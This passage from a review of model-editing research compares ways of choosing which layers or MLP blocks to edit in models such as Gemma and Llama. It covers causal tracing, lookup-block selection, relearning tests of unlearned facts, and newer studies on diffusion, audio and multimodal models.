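
For a dataset of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states of each layer, and chose the MLP blocks in the layers where accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they used path patching to find the components that act directly on the logits, and then the MLP blocks that act most strongly through those components. They made the edits by ordinary fine-tuning towards a false answer, changing only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The lookup, causal-tracing and random selections all had the same number of trainable weights.

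In the main experiment they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes:

- **Multiple choice.** Only the edits to the lookup blocks carried over well when the question offered four sports to choose from. Their rate of new answers exceeded that of every other selection by more than 40 per cent.
- **Relearning.** Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup blocks.
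- **Reading the hidden states.** After edits guided by output effects, classifiers could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100 per cent accuracy. They found it least often after edits to the lookup blocks.

The relearning test is the most persuasive because one athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so the second half could hardly return unless the weights still held some trace of it. With only three sports, lucky guesses inflate the figures, so the difference between 63 and 20 per cent is more informative than either number alone. The third test is less independent because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to choose the blocks.

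The lookup blocks' advantage did not appear in every test. When the edit changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player at once, most selections did about equally well, though the lookup blocks were slightly ahead on multiple choice. On CounterFact, the lookup blocks led on multiple choice and paraphrases, but the edited facts were so hard to relearn under any selection that the relearning test could not distinguish between the selections.

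These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since the edits it guided often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They also show that the location of an edit matters when the aim is to remove a fact rather than just change one answer. They come closer than ROME to showing where facts are stored, but Guo and colleagues chose one set of blocks for all the athletes, so they did not locate any single athlete's sport. The results would also be the same if those blocks were a stage that every such fact has to pass through rather than the place where the facts are stored.

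*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on unlearning (making a model forget selected material), describes contrary evidence from controlled experiments, in which changing randomly chosen regions of the weights worked as well as changing the regions that localisation had selected. Guo and colleagues also tested random selections, but theirs did worse than the lookup blocks. The two findings are compatible if changing random regions only suppresses the answer, because suppression would pass a test of the model's outputs but might fail a relearning test.

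### Choosing layers by tracing in newer models

Developers of editing methods still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the six adjacent layers with the largest summed effect, chosen separately for each model. In Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so layers chosen for the base model may not suit the tuned one.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit. The study used MEMIT to edit 500 facts in a batch, moved a window of four layers through each of two diffusion models, and ranked the windows by how often the edited model produced the new answer. In LLaDA, this ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from causal tracing. In Dream, tracing scores fell after the early-to-middle layers, but editing success did not follow the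 same pattern, even though tracing, knockout and gradients agreed closely with one another. The layers that carry a fact are therefore not necessarily the best layers to edit, and a better localisation method would not remove this mismatch. The study chose its edit layers by measuring editing success directly.

Two studies of models that also process sound or images report more encouraging results. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. Edits worked better at the subject's last word for text and at its first word for speech, as the traces had indicated. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma3. Tracing raised the score on a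 fine-grained test of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but it lowered the corresponding score for preserving other knowledge from 19.8 to 17.4, and three other measures changed by less than half a point. The last layers are an easy baseline to beat, and a fixed block in the early middle of the network, which did so well in GPT-J, would have been a harder one.

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied four models whose answers to questions about changing facts were out of date, and found that an edit corrected more answers at layers where patching had less effect. The rank correlations across layers were between −0.67 and −0.98. In Mistral, the edit corrected 45 per cent of the test cases at an early layer where patching did almost nothing, compared with 32 per cent at the layer where patching worked best. The edit added a fixed vector to the activations, so the result does not transfer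 directly to changes in the weights.

Most of these comparisons average over facts before comparing layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so the favourable ones do not address the fact-by-fact result in GPT-J. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on further models has confirmed that the choice of layer predicts success better than tracing does. The paper's own method uses the gradients for the old and new answers to select a layer where a change to the weights should take effect, without first locating where the model stores the fact.
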